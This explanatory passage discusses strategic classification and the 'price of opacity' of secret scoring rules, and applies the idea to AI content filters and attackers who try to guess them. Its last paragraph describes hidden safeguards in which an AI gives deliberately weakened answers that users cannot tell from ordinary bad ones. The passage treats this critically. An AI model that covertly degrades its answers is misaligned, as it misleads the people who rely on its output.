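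Hardt and colleagues nevertheless warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that secrecy can also make a rule less accurate. Suppose the cut-off is 52 but candidates think it is 51. Qualified candidates with 50 add one point and stop, those with 51 do nothing, and the rule wrongly rejects them all. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

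$$\text{error when people guess the rule} - \text{error when they know it}$$

Keeping a scoring rule secret can do a lot of harm. In experiments with loan data, secrecy particularly hurt people with few social connections to learn from. But secrecy can also help, and for AI filters it may often do so, since honest users rarely adjust their requests to suit a filter and an attacker who guesses the rule wrong is more likely to fail.

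Even so, this calculation leaves out a disadvantage of hidden safeguards. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer can't tell it apart from an ordinary bad one, and may rely on it. When users see a refusal, they can complain about it, as they did about Fable 5's visible filters.
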